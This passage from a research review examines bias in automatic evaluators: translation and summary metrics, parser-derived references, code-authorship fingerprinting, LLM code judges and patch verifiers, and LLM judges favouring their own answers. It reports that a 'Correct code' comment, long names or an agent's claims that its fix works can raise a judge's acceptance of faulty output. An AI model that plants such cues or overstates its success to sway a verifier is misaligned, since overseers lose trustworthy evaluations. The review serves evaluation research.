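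XCOMET scored NLLB-Greedy above ONLINE-M, although people rated ONLINE-M 1.1 points higher. Imprecision alone should not cause this, because it should pull systems' scores towards the average without changing their order. XCOMET also overrated both NLLB systems in all three language pairs. On English–German translations, it overrated them by 1.1 and 1.8 points, but the worst system, AIRC, by only 0.6. Something about the NLLB translations seems to inflate their scores, but a bias towards their style would explain this as well as recognition of the system would.

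WMT includes a baseline that uses only the identity of the source system. Random-sysname gives each system a fixed score based on its name and adds random noise. It ranks near the bottom, but this is little evidence about how useful source-system priors would be, because its fixed scores barely correlate with quality. Dilanni and Deutsch list its pooled correlation with human ratings as 0.02 for Chinese–English and 0.06 for English–German. A content-blind probe fitted to each system's average human rating would be a better comparison.

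### Metrics that favour systems like themselves

Reference-free metrics can favour some systems without identifying which system produced a translation. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) argues that such a metric is implicitly a translation system, because it can score any proposed translation of a source text and someone can search for the one with the highest score. Using the metric to evaluate other systems then amounts to comparing their translations with that one.

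Prism-src explicitly favors output like its own model's, because it scores a translation by the average log-probability of the words under that model. For example, the German word "Kater" can mean a tomcat or a hangover. Prism-src gave −1.6 to a correct human translation about a hangover and a higher score, −0.4, to its own model's version, in which the man has "one powerful cat".

Deutsch and colleagues generated translations that scored highly on each metric and measured how closely other systems' translations resembled them. Across systems, this resemblance correlated with the metric's scores at an average of 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE, which is trained on human ratings. Prism-src also scored all but one of the German–English systems above the human reference translations.

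The correlations could arise even if the rankings are fair, because better systems will resemble a metric's own translations more if those translations are good. Deutsch and colleagues also relied on other automatic metrics, not people, to judge quality. They acknowledge that Agrawal and colleagues found no sign in 2021 that resemblance to Prism-src's output earned systems a higher rank than they deserved. The results establish a preference for a kind of text, not source recognition, since a new system would benefit if its output were similar. Self-preference in language-model judges may partly work the same way.

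### Copying as a stand-in for accuracy

Reference-free metrics for summaries give more direct evidence of reliance on a surface cue. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared two learned metrics, FactCC and DAE, with density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article. Both metrics are meant to check whether a summary is faithful to the article. Copied text is usually faithful, but density cannot distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much. DAE's scores correlated at 0.76 with density and only 0.38 with human ratings. For FactCC, the figures were 0.59 and 0.36.

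The next test was to pick the more faithful of two summarisation systems, with pairs drawn first from all 16 systems and then only from those that are faithful but copy little.

| Metric | All system pairs | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| FactCC retrained on a newer model | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

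The learned metrics matched density on the full set and, like density, did worse than guessing among the systems that copy little. This can happen without the metrics identifying the source system. Density helps on the full set because systems differ in how much they copy, and it stops helping once they copy about equally.

To train the last model, Durmus and colleagues added a second output that predicts density from the model's internal representation, and adjusted the representation to make that prediction harder. This improved accuracy on both sets, whereas a similar penalty on length and win rate had left the text-only judge of emotion descriptions near chance. The training data may explain the difference. FactCC is trained on article sentences that its developers altered automatically, so its labels do not depend on which summarisation system wrote the text.

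## Parse trees, program code and software patches

Unlike FactCC's training labels, the labels in collections of parse trees sometimes depend on a source system, because people often make them by correcting one parser's output. Program code can also reveal its source system, because the same program can be written in very different ways. A function that adds up a list might call its running sum "total" or "acc", use a loop or a built-in command, carry a comment, or write a line to a log. These choices don't affect the result, and each language model tends to make them similarly from one program to the next.

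Habits that are weak individually can together be a strong cue to the source. Suppose two models have opposite habits in ten such choices, and each follows its own habit 70% of the time, independently for each choice. A single choice then identifies the author with 70% accuracy. Picking the model whose habits match most of the ten choices, and guessing when there is a tie, raises this to 90%.

### References corrected from a parser's output

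A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, called its head, and labels the relation between them, such as subject or object. Developers compare the parser's trees with reference trees and report the share of words with the right head and label. Annotators often make the reference trees by correcting an existing parser's output, which is faster than working from scratch. The risk is anchoring, people's tendency to keep their judgments close to a value they have already seen.

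*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) measured this effect on 360 sentences written by learners of English. Five trained students switched roles between sentences. For each sentence, one wrote an annotation from scratch, a second reviewed it, a third corrected the Turbo parser's output, and a fourth corrected the RBG parser's output. The three who worked from drafts did not know whether a person or a parser had produced them. The result was three references for each sentence, and each parser's score depended on which reference was used.

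| Reference made from | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's annotation | 82.29% | 82.05% |
| Turbo's output | 89.16% | 84.86% |
| RBG's output | 84.42% | 87.87% |

The two parsers score equally well against the first standard, but each leads by three to four points when the reference started from its own output. Each also scores two to three points higher against a reference based on the other parser's output than against the first standard.

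Overlooked errors can produce both effects. Suppose two parsers each get 80 of 100 words right, and 15 of their 20 errors are the same. A reviewer corrects the first parser's output to make the reference but misses 8 errors, 6 of which the second parser also made. The first parser now matches the reference on 88 words. The second matches on 84, because it gains the 6 shared errors but loses 2 words that it got right and the reference has wrong.

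In this way, the source system influences the labels before anyone trains an evaluator. Even a program that only counts matches with the reference will favour the parser used to make it, and an evaluator trained on such labels could gain accuracy by learning that parser's typical choices. The same could happen when people make a reference by correcting a language model's draft.

The reference based on a person's annotation might also be biased, since its reviewer started from a draft too. Berzak and colleagues therefore had the fifth student, who had not worked on the sentence, choose between the references wherever they differed. These judges preferred the person-based choice of head in 64% of disagreements with the Turbo reference and 61% of those with the RBG reference. The preference rose to 78 or 79% where a reviewer had accepted a head that only one of the parsers had chosen. Where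 both parsers had made the same choice, it was 58% for heads and close to even for relation labels. The errors that favour one parser therefore seem to be mostly real mistakes, while some of the advantage that both parsers gain may come from equally defensible analyses.

A later experiment had more favourable results for parser drafts. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023), four annotators analysed Czech newspaper text, sometimes from scratch and sometimes from a parser's draft. With no other aids, they got 95.0% of heads and labels right when they started from a draft and 94.5% when they worked from scratch, which took almost 1.7 times as long. The parser was more accurate than those in the 2016 experiment, with about 91% of heads and labels right on its standard test, so it left fewer errors to overlook.

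Equal accuracy does not rule out parser bias, however. Annotators who start from a parser's draft may make as many mistakes as those who start without one, but if they copy their mistakes from the parser, its score will still rise. Agreement between annotators was slightly higher with a draft, and Mikulová and colleagues suggest that the draft influenced the annotators' judgments. They did not report the parser's score against each kind of annotation separately, but they published the individual annotations, so the comparison needs no new labelling.

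### How well code reveals its author

Trained classifiers can identify which model wrote a program about as well as they can identify which model wrote a chat answer. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), a classifier picked the correct model out of five for 95.4% of C programs, and it distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o 97.6% of the time. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) reports consistent differences between four models across four programming languages.

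For *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 server programs, ten from each of 20 models for each of 250 tasks. One classifier identified the source model for 95.8% of programs when choosing among five OpenAI models and for 86.0% when choosing among all 20. After a tool replaced the names in the programs with short ones, accuracy was still 90.0% and 83.6%. Tihanyi and colleagues conclude that classifiers use the structure of a program and the way data moves through it. That is plausible, but shortening names usually leaves error messages and other quoted text intact, and these could also reveal the model.

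With short Python functions, recognition depends more on which two models are compared. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) trained a simple classifier to decide which of two solutions came from a given model. The classifier was right in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the pair. After they removed comments and type hints and standardised local names and layout, it was right in 58 to 96%.

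Language models without such training often attributed a style to the wrong model. Barkhordar and Thapa showed GPT-5.3-Codex pairs of solutions, one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and asked which was by Opus. It was right only 7.8% of the time, far worse than guessing. Opus had included a docstring, a short description at the top of a function, in only 7 of its 257 solutions, but GPT-5.3-Codex tended to attribute the solution with a docstring to Claude. Another Claude model, Haiku 4.5, writes docstrings 98% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex may have generalised from models like Haiku, or it may have attributed the more polished solution to the model it considered stronger.

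Coding agents leave additional cues in the text around their code. On GitHub, an agent proposes a change in a pull request, which has a description and one or more commit messages. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) classified 33,580 pull requests by which of five agents had made them, with an F1 of 97.2%. The most distinctive habit was OpenAI Codex's use of multi-line commit messages.

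A follow-up, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), identified which agent made each pull request with an F1 of 0.96 after removing agents' names, links and standard templates, which had added only 0.026 to the score. Nearly all the useful information was in the descriptions and commit messages, and the code added almost nothing to them. F1 fell to 0.84 when every agent counted equally, because the rarer agents were harder to recognise and Codex made 65% of the pull requests.

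The code was a weaker clue to the source in pull requests than in whole programs, possibly because a change to an existing project has to fit that project's conventions, which leaves an agent less room for its own habits. The pull requests also came from different projects and tasks, whereas Tihanyi and colleagues gave every model the same tasks.

### Judges of equivalent programs

A judge of code, like a translation metric, can favour a system without recognising it, by rewarding one of its habits. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* with 2,000 programs that people had submitted to programming contests. The programs were in five languages, and half were correct. The researchers removed all comments and then altered each program in six ways that left its behaviour unchanged. Given the task and the program, language-model judges classified the program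 as correct or incorrect.

The table shows the share of Python programs that each judge accepted, converted from accuracy. The first number is for correct programs and the second for incorrect ones. An ideal judge would accept 100% and 0%, whatever the change.

| Change | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 / 36.9 | 79.7 / 36.5 | 64.2 / 19.3 | 49.0 / 16.5 |
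| Comment "Correct code" | 92.2 / 49.0 | 88.1 / 48.2 | 82.8 / 34.7 | 83.3 / 41.9 |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6 / 39.2 | 81.3 / 39.8 | 63.2 / 18.7 | 46.2 / 16.5 |
| Comment implying a novice author | 79.6 / 29.0 | 76.0 / 32.2 | 53.2 / 13.2 | 49.5 / 15.1 |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5 / 17.5 | 68.8 / 23.5 | 48.7 / 14.5 | 24.5 / 7.0 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3 / 44.6 | 84.3 / 48.2 | 73.0 / 31.0 | 50.0 / 18.1 |
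| One unused function | 77.7 / 32.8 | 81.6 / 43.2 | 60.7 / 19.8 | 44.4 / 17.2 |

The comment "Correct code" made every judge more willing to accept programs, whether or not they worked. Claims of expertise had a much smaller effect. Comments describing the wrong task made judges much less willing to accept programs, though a human reviewer might also doubt such code.

The comment "Correct code" did not necessarily make the judges worse at telling good programs from bad ones. With the comment, the gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad programs shrank by 3 to 5 points for GPT-4o and Gemini and grew for Claude and Llama. If every program in a benchmark carried this comment, a judge's overall accuracy might barely change.

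The harm arises when systems differ in how they write code. Suppose two systems both write correct programs 60% of the time, but only one adds the comment. At the rates in the table, the Llama judge would accept 67% of that system's programs and 36% of the other's. It would even accept 42% of the programs from a system that added the comment but wrote only incorrect programs.

Moon and colleagues also found that Gemini became more lenient when the random names had two or more letters, and that this effect grew with length up to 48 letters. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across judges, but adding eight raised Gemini's acceptance of incorrect programs from 36.5% to 53.4%. A system that writes long names and many helper functions could therefore gain an advantage with such a judge.

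Moon and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by having Gemini write test cases before giving its verdict. The average shift caused by the six changes fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points on incorrect programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. Accuracy on unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. Larger judges were not reliably more robust. Comments about the wrong task shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average and GPT-4o mini's by 16.1. These judges are all much older than current models, so the effects may differ in size today.

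### Verifiers that read an agent's record

A coding agent fixes a reported problem by reading files, running commands and editing code. It produces a patch, which is a set of changes to the software, and a record of what it thought and did. An execution-free verifier uses the patch and the record to predict whether the patch works, without running it. The record can contain useful evidence, such as the output of a test the agent ran. It also contains the agent's account of its success, which resembles the comment "Correct code".

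Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer YES or NO after reading the problem, the record and the patch. The score is the share of probability that the model gives to YES:

$$s^{EF} = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

One test of a verifier used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with hidden tests. An agent attempted each problem 26 times, and the verifier chose the attempt it scored highest. A single attempt solved 34.4% of problems. A perfect verifier would have reached 64.4%, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved.

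To find out what the verifier relied on, Jain and colleagues trained further versions with parts of the input left out.

| Input | Accuracy of verdicts | Problems solved, best of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full record | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Apparently the same, without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies heavily on the agent's thoughts. The accuracy figures fit this, since removing the thoughts lowers accuracy almost as much as removing the whole record. But on the more practical measure, removing the thoughts lowers the score by only 1.4 points, or about 7 of the 500 problems, while removing the whole record lowers it by 5.2. Other parts of the record, such as test output, may therefore matter more when choosing between attempts. We also can't conclude from this experiment that thoughts matter more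 than the patch, because every version included the patch.

Jain and colleagues also examined a patch that the verifier had wrongly accepted. The verifier's attention was highest on passages where the agent declared that the fix worked and that it had handled unusual cases. This suggests that these claims may have influenced the verdict, but attention does not show what would have changed it. A more direct test would be to rewrite the agent's claims while keeping the patch and the test output the same.

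The alternative is to run tests. Jain and colleagues trained a second agent to write tests for each problem and counted how many each patch passed, after discarding patches that broke existing functions. Choosing patches this way solved 43.7% of problems, about as many as the verifier did. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked incorrect ones, so ties were common. Occasionally, an incorrect patch passed a faulty test that a correct patch failed.

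Combining the two methods solved 51.0%. The combined score for attempt $k$ is

$$s^{H}_k = \text{Top}_n(s^{EF}_k) + s^{EB}_k$$

where $s^{EB}_k$ is the number of tests passed. $\text{Top}_n$ keeps the verifier's score if it is among the $n$ highest and otherwise rules the attempt out. Since the verifier's score lies between 0 and 1, it only decides between patches that pass equally many tests. An agent's confident tone can't change the test results, but it can still break a tie or keep a patch on the shortlist. With only the project's existing tests, the combination solved 47.4%, so the newly written tests contributed about half of the gain over the verifier alone.

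All 26 attempts came from one agent, so recognising the agent could not help to choose between them. The experiment is evidence that the evaluator relied on what the agent wrote, including its surface form, but not that it recognised the source.

The verifier might still have learned to recognize the source during training. Its training data included the agent's own records and records that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced for training the agent. Jain and colleagues had kept only Sonnet's successful attempts when training the agent. Unless they added failed ones for the verifier, every record in Sonnet's style from that part of the data was a success. The verifier might then prefer the agent's attempts that most resemble Sonnet's.

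### Whether the agent's identity predicts success

Testing whether a verifier recognizes which agent wrote a patch requires patches from several agents. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, provide 1,340 patches by four agents for 335 problems. They built the set to test R4P, a verifier that compares four patches for the same problem and predicts which are correct. R4P does not receive the agents' records. Xu and colleagues also removed patches that were empty or changed only comments or tests, so that a verifier could not gain from spotting them.

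The agents combine two frameworks, OpenHands and SWE-agent, with different language models. For each agent, the table compares R4P with a rule that gives all of that agent's patches the same verdict, whichever is right more often.

| Agent | Patches that work | Same verdict for all | R4P |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with Devstral Small | 66.6% | 66.6% | 74.0% |
| OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4% | 59.4% | 72.8% |
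| SWE-agent with GPT-4o | 33.1% | 66.9% | 75.2% |
| SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.6% | 59.4% | 66.9% |
| All | 49.9% | 63.1% | 72.2% |

An evaluator that knew only the agent's name could therefore get 63.1% of verdicts right, compared with about 50% without it. This is slightly better than GPT-4o, which got 61.2% right after reading the patches, and R4P's base model, which got 61.9%. Ranking the patches by their agents' success rates would give an AUC of about 0.65. The evaluator wouldn't have to distinguish all four agents, because most OpenHands patches work and most SWE-agent patches do not.

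R4P does not seem to rely on this shortcut. It beats the rule by 7 to 13 points for every agent, which an evaluator that treats all of an agent's patches alike could not do. It was also trained only on patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands, so the labels contained no information about which agents do better.

R4P might instead have learned to recognise easy problems, as trained translation metrics recognise easy sentences. Xu and colleagues removed this advantage in another test, where R4P had to choose between a working and a failing patch for the same problem. It was right 69.8% of the time. But the two patches usually come from different agents, so the agent's identity becomes useful again. If the agents' successes were independent, always choosing the more successful agent's patch would be right in about 69% of such pairs. An evaluator that knew only how hard each problem was and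 how often each agent succeeded could therefore do well on both tests.

Comparing several attempts by one agent at the same problem rules out both explanations. Xu and colleagues also built an agent called Mini-SE, which solved 26.2% of problems with one attempt and 32.8% when R4P chose among 16 attempts. The R2E-Gym verifier similarly improved results from 34.4% to 42.8%. Both verifiers must respond to something that differs between attempts by the same agent, which could be correctness or a surface feature correlated with it.

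Verifiers that read records may be more closely tied to particular agents. Xu and colleagues tested several on an agent called DeepSWE, and those trained on other agents' records did worse than DeepSWE's own verifier. R4P, which doesn't read records, did almost as well as DeepSWE's own. This fits Ghaleb's finding that agents differ more in how they describe changes than in the changes themselves. But a verifier can fail on an unfamiliar agent without recognising any agent, as the translation estimators did on T5.

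### Hiding the record from the evaluator

One remedy is to withhold the record. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, did this for every method they compared, citing the R2E-Gym results. In their own method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the software project and writes a checklist of what a good patch should do. GPT-5 then marks each item as met or not, and the score is the weighted share of items met:

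$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the patch meets item $i$ and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w_i$ runs from 1 for desirable items to 3 for essential ones. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved when each method chose among 16 attempts by one model.

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by Sonnet | 33.6% | 49.0% |
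| Similarity to a patch written by Sonnet | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 judging the patch directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklist did best with both models. But since no method received the record, the comparison doesn't show whether hiding it helped. Each set of attempts also came from a single model, so it is unclear whether the checklist would treat different agents equally.

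Scoring patches by their similarity to Sonnet's patch resembles scoring parsers against a reference made from one parser's output. A correct fix that looks different loses points, and an agent that writes like Sonnet could gain an advantage. A checklist reduces this risk if it describes only the required behaviour, but some of these checklists also specified where to make the change. Some of the human developers' original fixes lost points for editing the code in a different place, although they all passed the hidden tests.

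## Language models judging their own outputs

The GPT-5 judge that compared software patches judged only patches by Qwen models, and none of its own. A language model that judges its own outputs may favour them even without any training on which systems usually win. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng suggest in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that judges prefer their own text partly because they recognise it. In their experiments on news summaries, the better a model was at picking out its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

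Later work has questioned this. A model may prefer its own outputs because they are better, and recognition may accompany the preference without causing it. Much of the evidence comes from older judges, such as GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, but two studies from the second half of 2026 cover GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

### Why a judge's win rate proves little

How often a judge prefers its own answers doesn't by itself show whether it is biased. A judge that prefers its own answer in 90% of comparisons may have written the better answer that often, and a weak model can overrate its answers and still rank them near the bottom. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided this problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge.

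Eight models answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. The measure of bias for an answer is

$$\text{bias} = \text{average rank from the seven other judges} - \text{rank from the answer's own model}$$

A positive value means the judge ranked its own answer higher than the others did. The rankings had no ties, so a judge's win rate also determines the average rank it gave itself.

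| Judge | Own answer's win rate | Average rank from itself | Average rank from others | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
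| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

When the models judge their own answers, Claude Opus 5 has the highest win rate but only the fourth-largest bias, because the other judges also rank its answers near the top. GPT-5.6 Sol has a lower win rate but three times the bias. Qwen 3.8 27B ranks its own answers below those of most other models, but still slightly higher than the other judges do.

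The average bias is 1.22 places, but the method overstates it slightly. When a judge moves its own answer up a list of eight, it pushes the other seven down, and the method then counts those lower ranks as outside judgments of the other models' answers. Correcting for this reduces the average to about 1.07 places.

It is unclear how much of this bias is harmful, because Ansari and colleagues had not finished the blinded physician review that could show whether Sol or the other judges rated Sol's answers more accurately. A model could also favor its own answers without recognizing them. Training gives it a standard for good answers, and if it both writes and judges by that standard, it will rank its own answers highly.

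### Reading questions with one correct answer

When questions have known answers, researchers can check whether a model that prefers its own answer does so because the answer is correct. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) used QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages of about 4,200 words. Five models each chose an option and gave a short reason. A judge then received the passage, the question and two models' answers, and judged which answer was correct.

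Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer. They presented each pair in both orders and dropped verdicts that changed with the order. They counted any remaining vote for the judge's own wrong answer as harmful self-preference.

The three larger models, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, showed harmful self-preference. DeepSeek-V3 judged that it beat the other models 73% of the time, but its true win rate was 66%. The two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, underrated themselves.

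In a separate prompt, the judges had to identify which of the two answers they had written. On pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, self-recognition and self-preference had a correlation of 0.63. This fits the recognition hypothesis but doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. A judge that can't recognise its own writing might claim whichever answer it rates as correct, and the same rating would then determine both its authorship claim and its preference.

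To test for a causal effect, Mahbub and Feng made the judge's own answers harder to recognise. Another model replaced two words in each with synonyms, avoiding common function words and words from the question. All five judges became better at spotting their own wrong answers. Four further judges improved too:

| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer is wrong | After two synonyms | Self-recognition | After two synonyms |
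|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Two checks count against the possibility that the synonyms lowered the judge's preference for the answers by making them worse. The same edits changed verdicts much less when the judge compared two other models' answers, and human raters who compared 500 answers before and after the edits found no difference in quality.

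The link to recognition is weaker. Mistral Small improved the most, although it rarely recognised its own answers before the edits and the edits barely changed that. The edits may have made the text less familiar in a way that affects the judge's verdict but not its guess about the author.

Lowering a judge's preference for its own answers also reduces accuracy when those answers are right. Over all pairs, including those where the judge's answer was correct, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three. The largest fall was 2.8%, for DeepSeek-V3.

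### When the judge rewrites its rival's answer

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the competing model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Self-recognition and harmful self-preference both rose, although giving both answers the same style should have removed self-preference if a familiar style causes it.

Their explanation is that, with no difference in style left, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which on these pairs was its own incorrect one. The paraphrasing could also have contributed, since a judge that had misunderstood the passage might have weakened the correct argument while rewriting it.

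Another experiment paired the judge's wrong answer with a reason written by the rival, and the rival's correct answer with a reason written by the judge. The three larger models became more likely to choose the correct answer, which suggests that their own writing influenced them more than their earlier choice of answer. However, larger models may also write more convincing reasons, and a convincing reason for the correct answer should make a judge more likely to choose it.

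Mahbub and Feng conclude that rewriting cannot remove self-preference completely, because the judge's verdict would then have to be independent of its own assessment of what is true. Such a judge would be of little use. Rewriting can reduce the influence of style, but the paraphrasing experiment suggests that this doesn't always make verdicts more accurate.

### Restyled code

Mahbub and Feng ran a similar test on short Python programs, with Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B as judges. Each judge had to choose between its own faulty solution and a correct solution from one of six other models. A separate coding model then rewrote the faulty solution in a different style, for example by replacing a loop with a more compact expression, but left the comments alone. The researchers discarded any rewrite that changed the program's output on the tests.

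The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Author of the correct solution | Judge's accuracy | After restyling | Self-recognition | After restyling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.3% | 35.7% | 35.7% | 30.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7% | 54.6% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 50.0% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.7% | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
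| Phi-3.5 Mini | 13.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 20.0% |

Accuracy rose against five of the six rivals. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose against three and stayed the same against the others. Some figures change in steps of a sixth or an eighth, so the samples are probably tiny.

Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to lower self-recognition, but the table doesn't support this well. Accuracy rose most against GPT-3.5 Turbo, where recognition did not fall, and did not change against Phi-3.5 Mini, where recognition fell most. Restyling may also have made the bugs easier to see.

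### Replacing the judge's answer with another wrong one

Harmful self-preference only occurs on questions that the judge got wrong. Those are often questions that it finds hard, so it may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compared the judge's votes for its own wrong answer with its votes for a wrong answer by somebody else:

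$$\Delta(x) = P_x(\text{own over better}) - P_x(\text{substitute over better})$$

The first term is the probability that the judge votes for its own answer to question $x$ over a better one. The second is the probability that it votes for a substitute, an inferior answer from another model, over that same better answer. If there are several substitutes, their votes are averaged. A mean $\Delta$ above zero indicates that the judge favours its own errors over other models' errors.

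Suppose a judge got four questions wrong and voted as follows:

| Question | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for the substitute | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Earlier methods would measure a harmful self-preference of 50%. But the judge would have given 45% of its vote to another model's wrong answer, so authorship accounts for at most 5 points. Controlling for this removes 90% of the original figure. With only four questions, a 5-point difference would not be statistically significant.

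Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Mahbub and Feng. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer significant. Roytburg and colleagues attribute that portion of the self-preference to the judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

The average includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when a judge votes more for the substitute than for its own answer. Among the 28 combinations of judge and task that remain significant, out of 54, the average reduction is about 75%. A few of the results show how much the judges differ:

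| Judge | Task | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over the substitute, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU (knowledge questions) | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | QuALITY | 35.3% | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | QuALITY | 30.0% | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | QuALITY | 33.5% | −7.6 |
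| GPT-4 | XSum (news summaries) | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The bias persists most clearly in larger models. On MMLU, it rises steadily with size across the Qwen2.5 judges, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B. On maths problems, only the two largest Qwen2.5 judges still showed a significant excess. All three judges tested on translation and truthfulness still showed one on both tasks. Roytburg and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-V3 as a judge on QuALITY, although it was the clearest case of harmful self-preference in the original study.

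Panickssery and colleagues first proposed the recognition hypothesis for news summaries. In that setting, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 favoured its own inferior summaries over the substitutes. Uncertainty alone should give a difference near zero, but it was −22.8. The substitutes for GPT-4 came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Their summaries may have been better than GPT-4's but still lost to the third summary, which could hide a real preference for GPT-4's own text.

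The control also doesn't show what causes the remaining bias. The judge and the substitute can give different wrong answers, so the judge may prefer its own output because it agrees with that answer. In a further test, Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over maths, code and MMLU, the excess was still 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5 32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5 72B. Agreement with the final answer can't explain this excess, so these judges must have responded to something in how they had written or argued for the answer. Most of the smaller judges had no excess in this test.

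Letting the judge reason before voting did not reliably help. For Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, the excess fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but for Qwen2.5 14B on maths it rose from −2.8 to 18.4.

Self-preference that comes from uncertainty still leads the judge to accept wrong answers. Hiding which model wrote an answer won't fix this when the judge can't solve the problem, but using a more capable judge or giving the judge a way to check the answer might.

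### GPT-5 and its own failed tests

Judges can also favour their own outputs when they score them one at a time against strict criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models write programs for 177 coding problems. The same models then judged whether each program would pass each of the problem's hidden tests. Running the tests showed whether each judgment was correct.

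The measure is how often a judge wrongly passes its own failed tests, divided by how often it wrongly passes unrelated models' failed tests. A ratio of 1 means the judge treats both equally.

| Judge | Own failed tests marked as passed | Unrelated models' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
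| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

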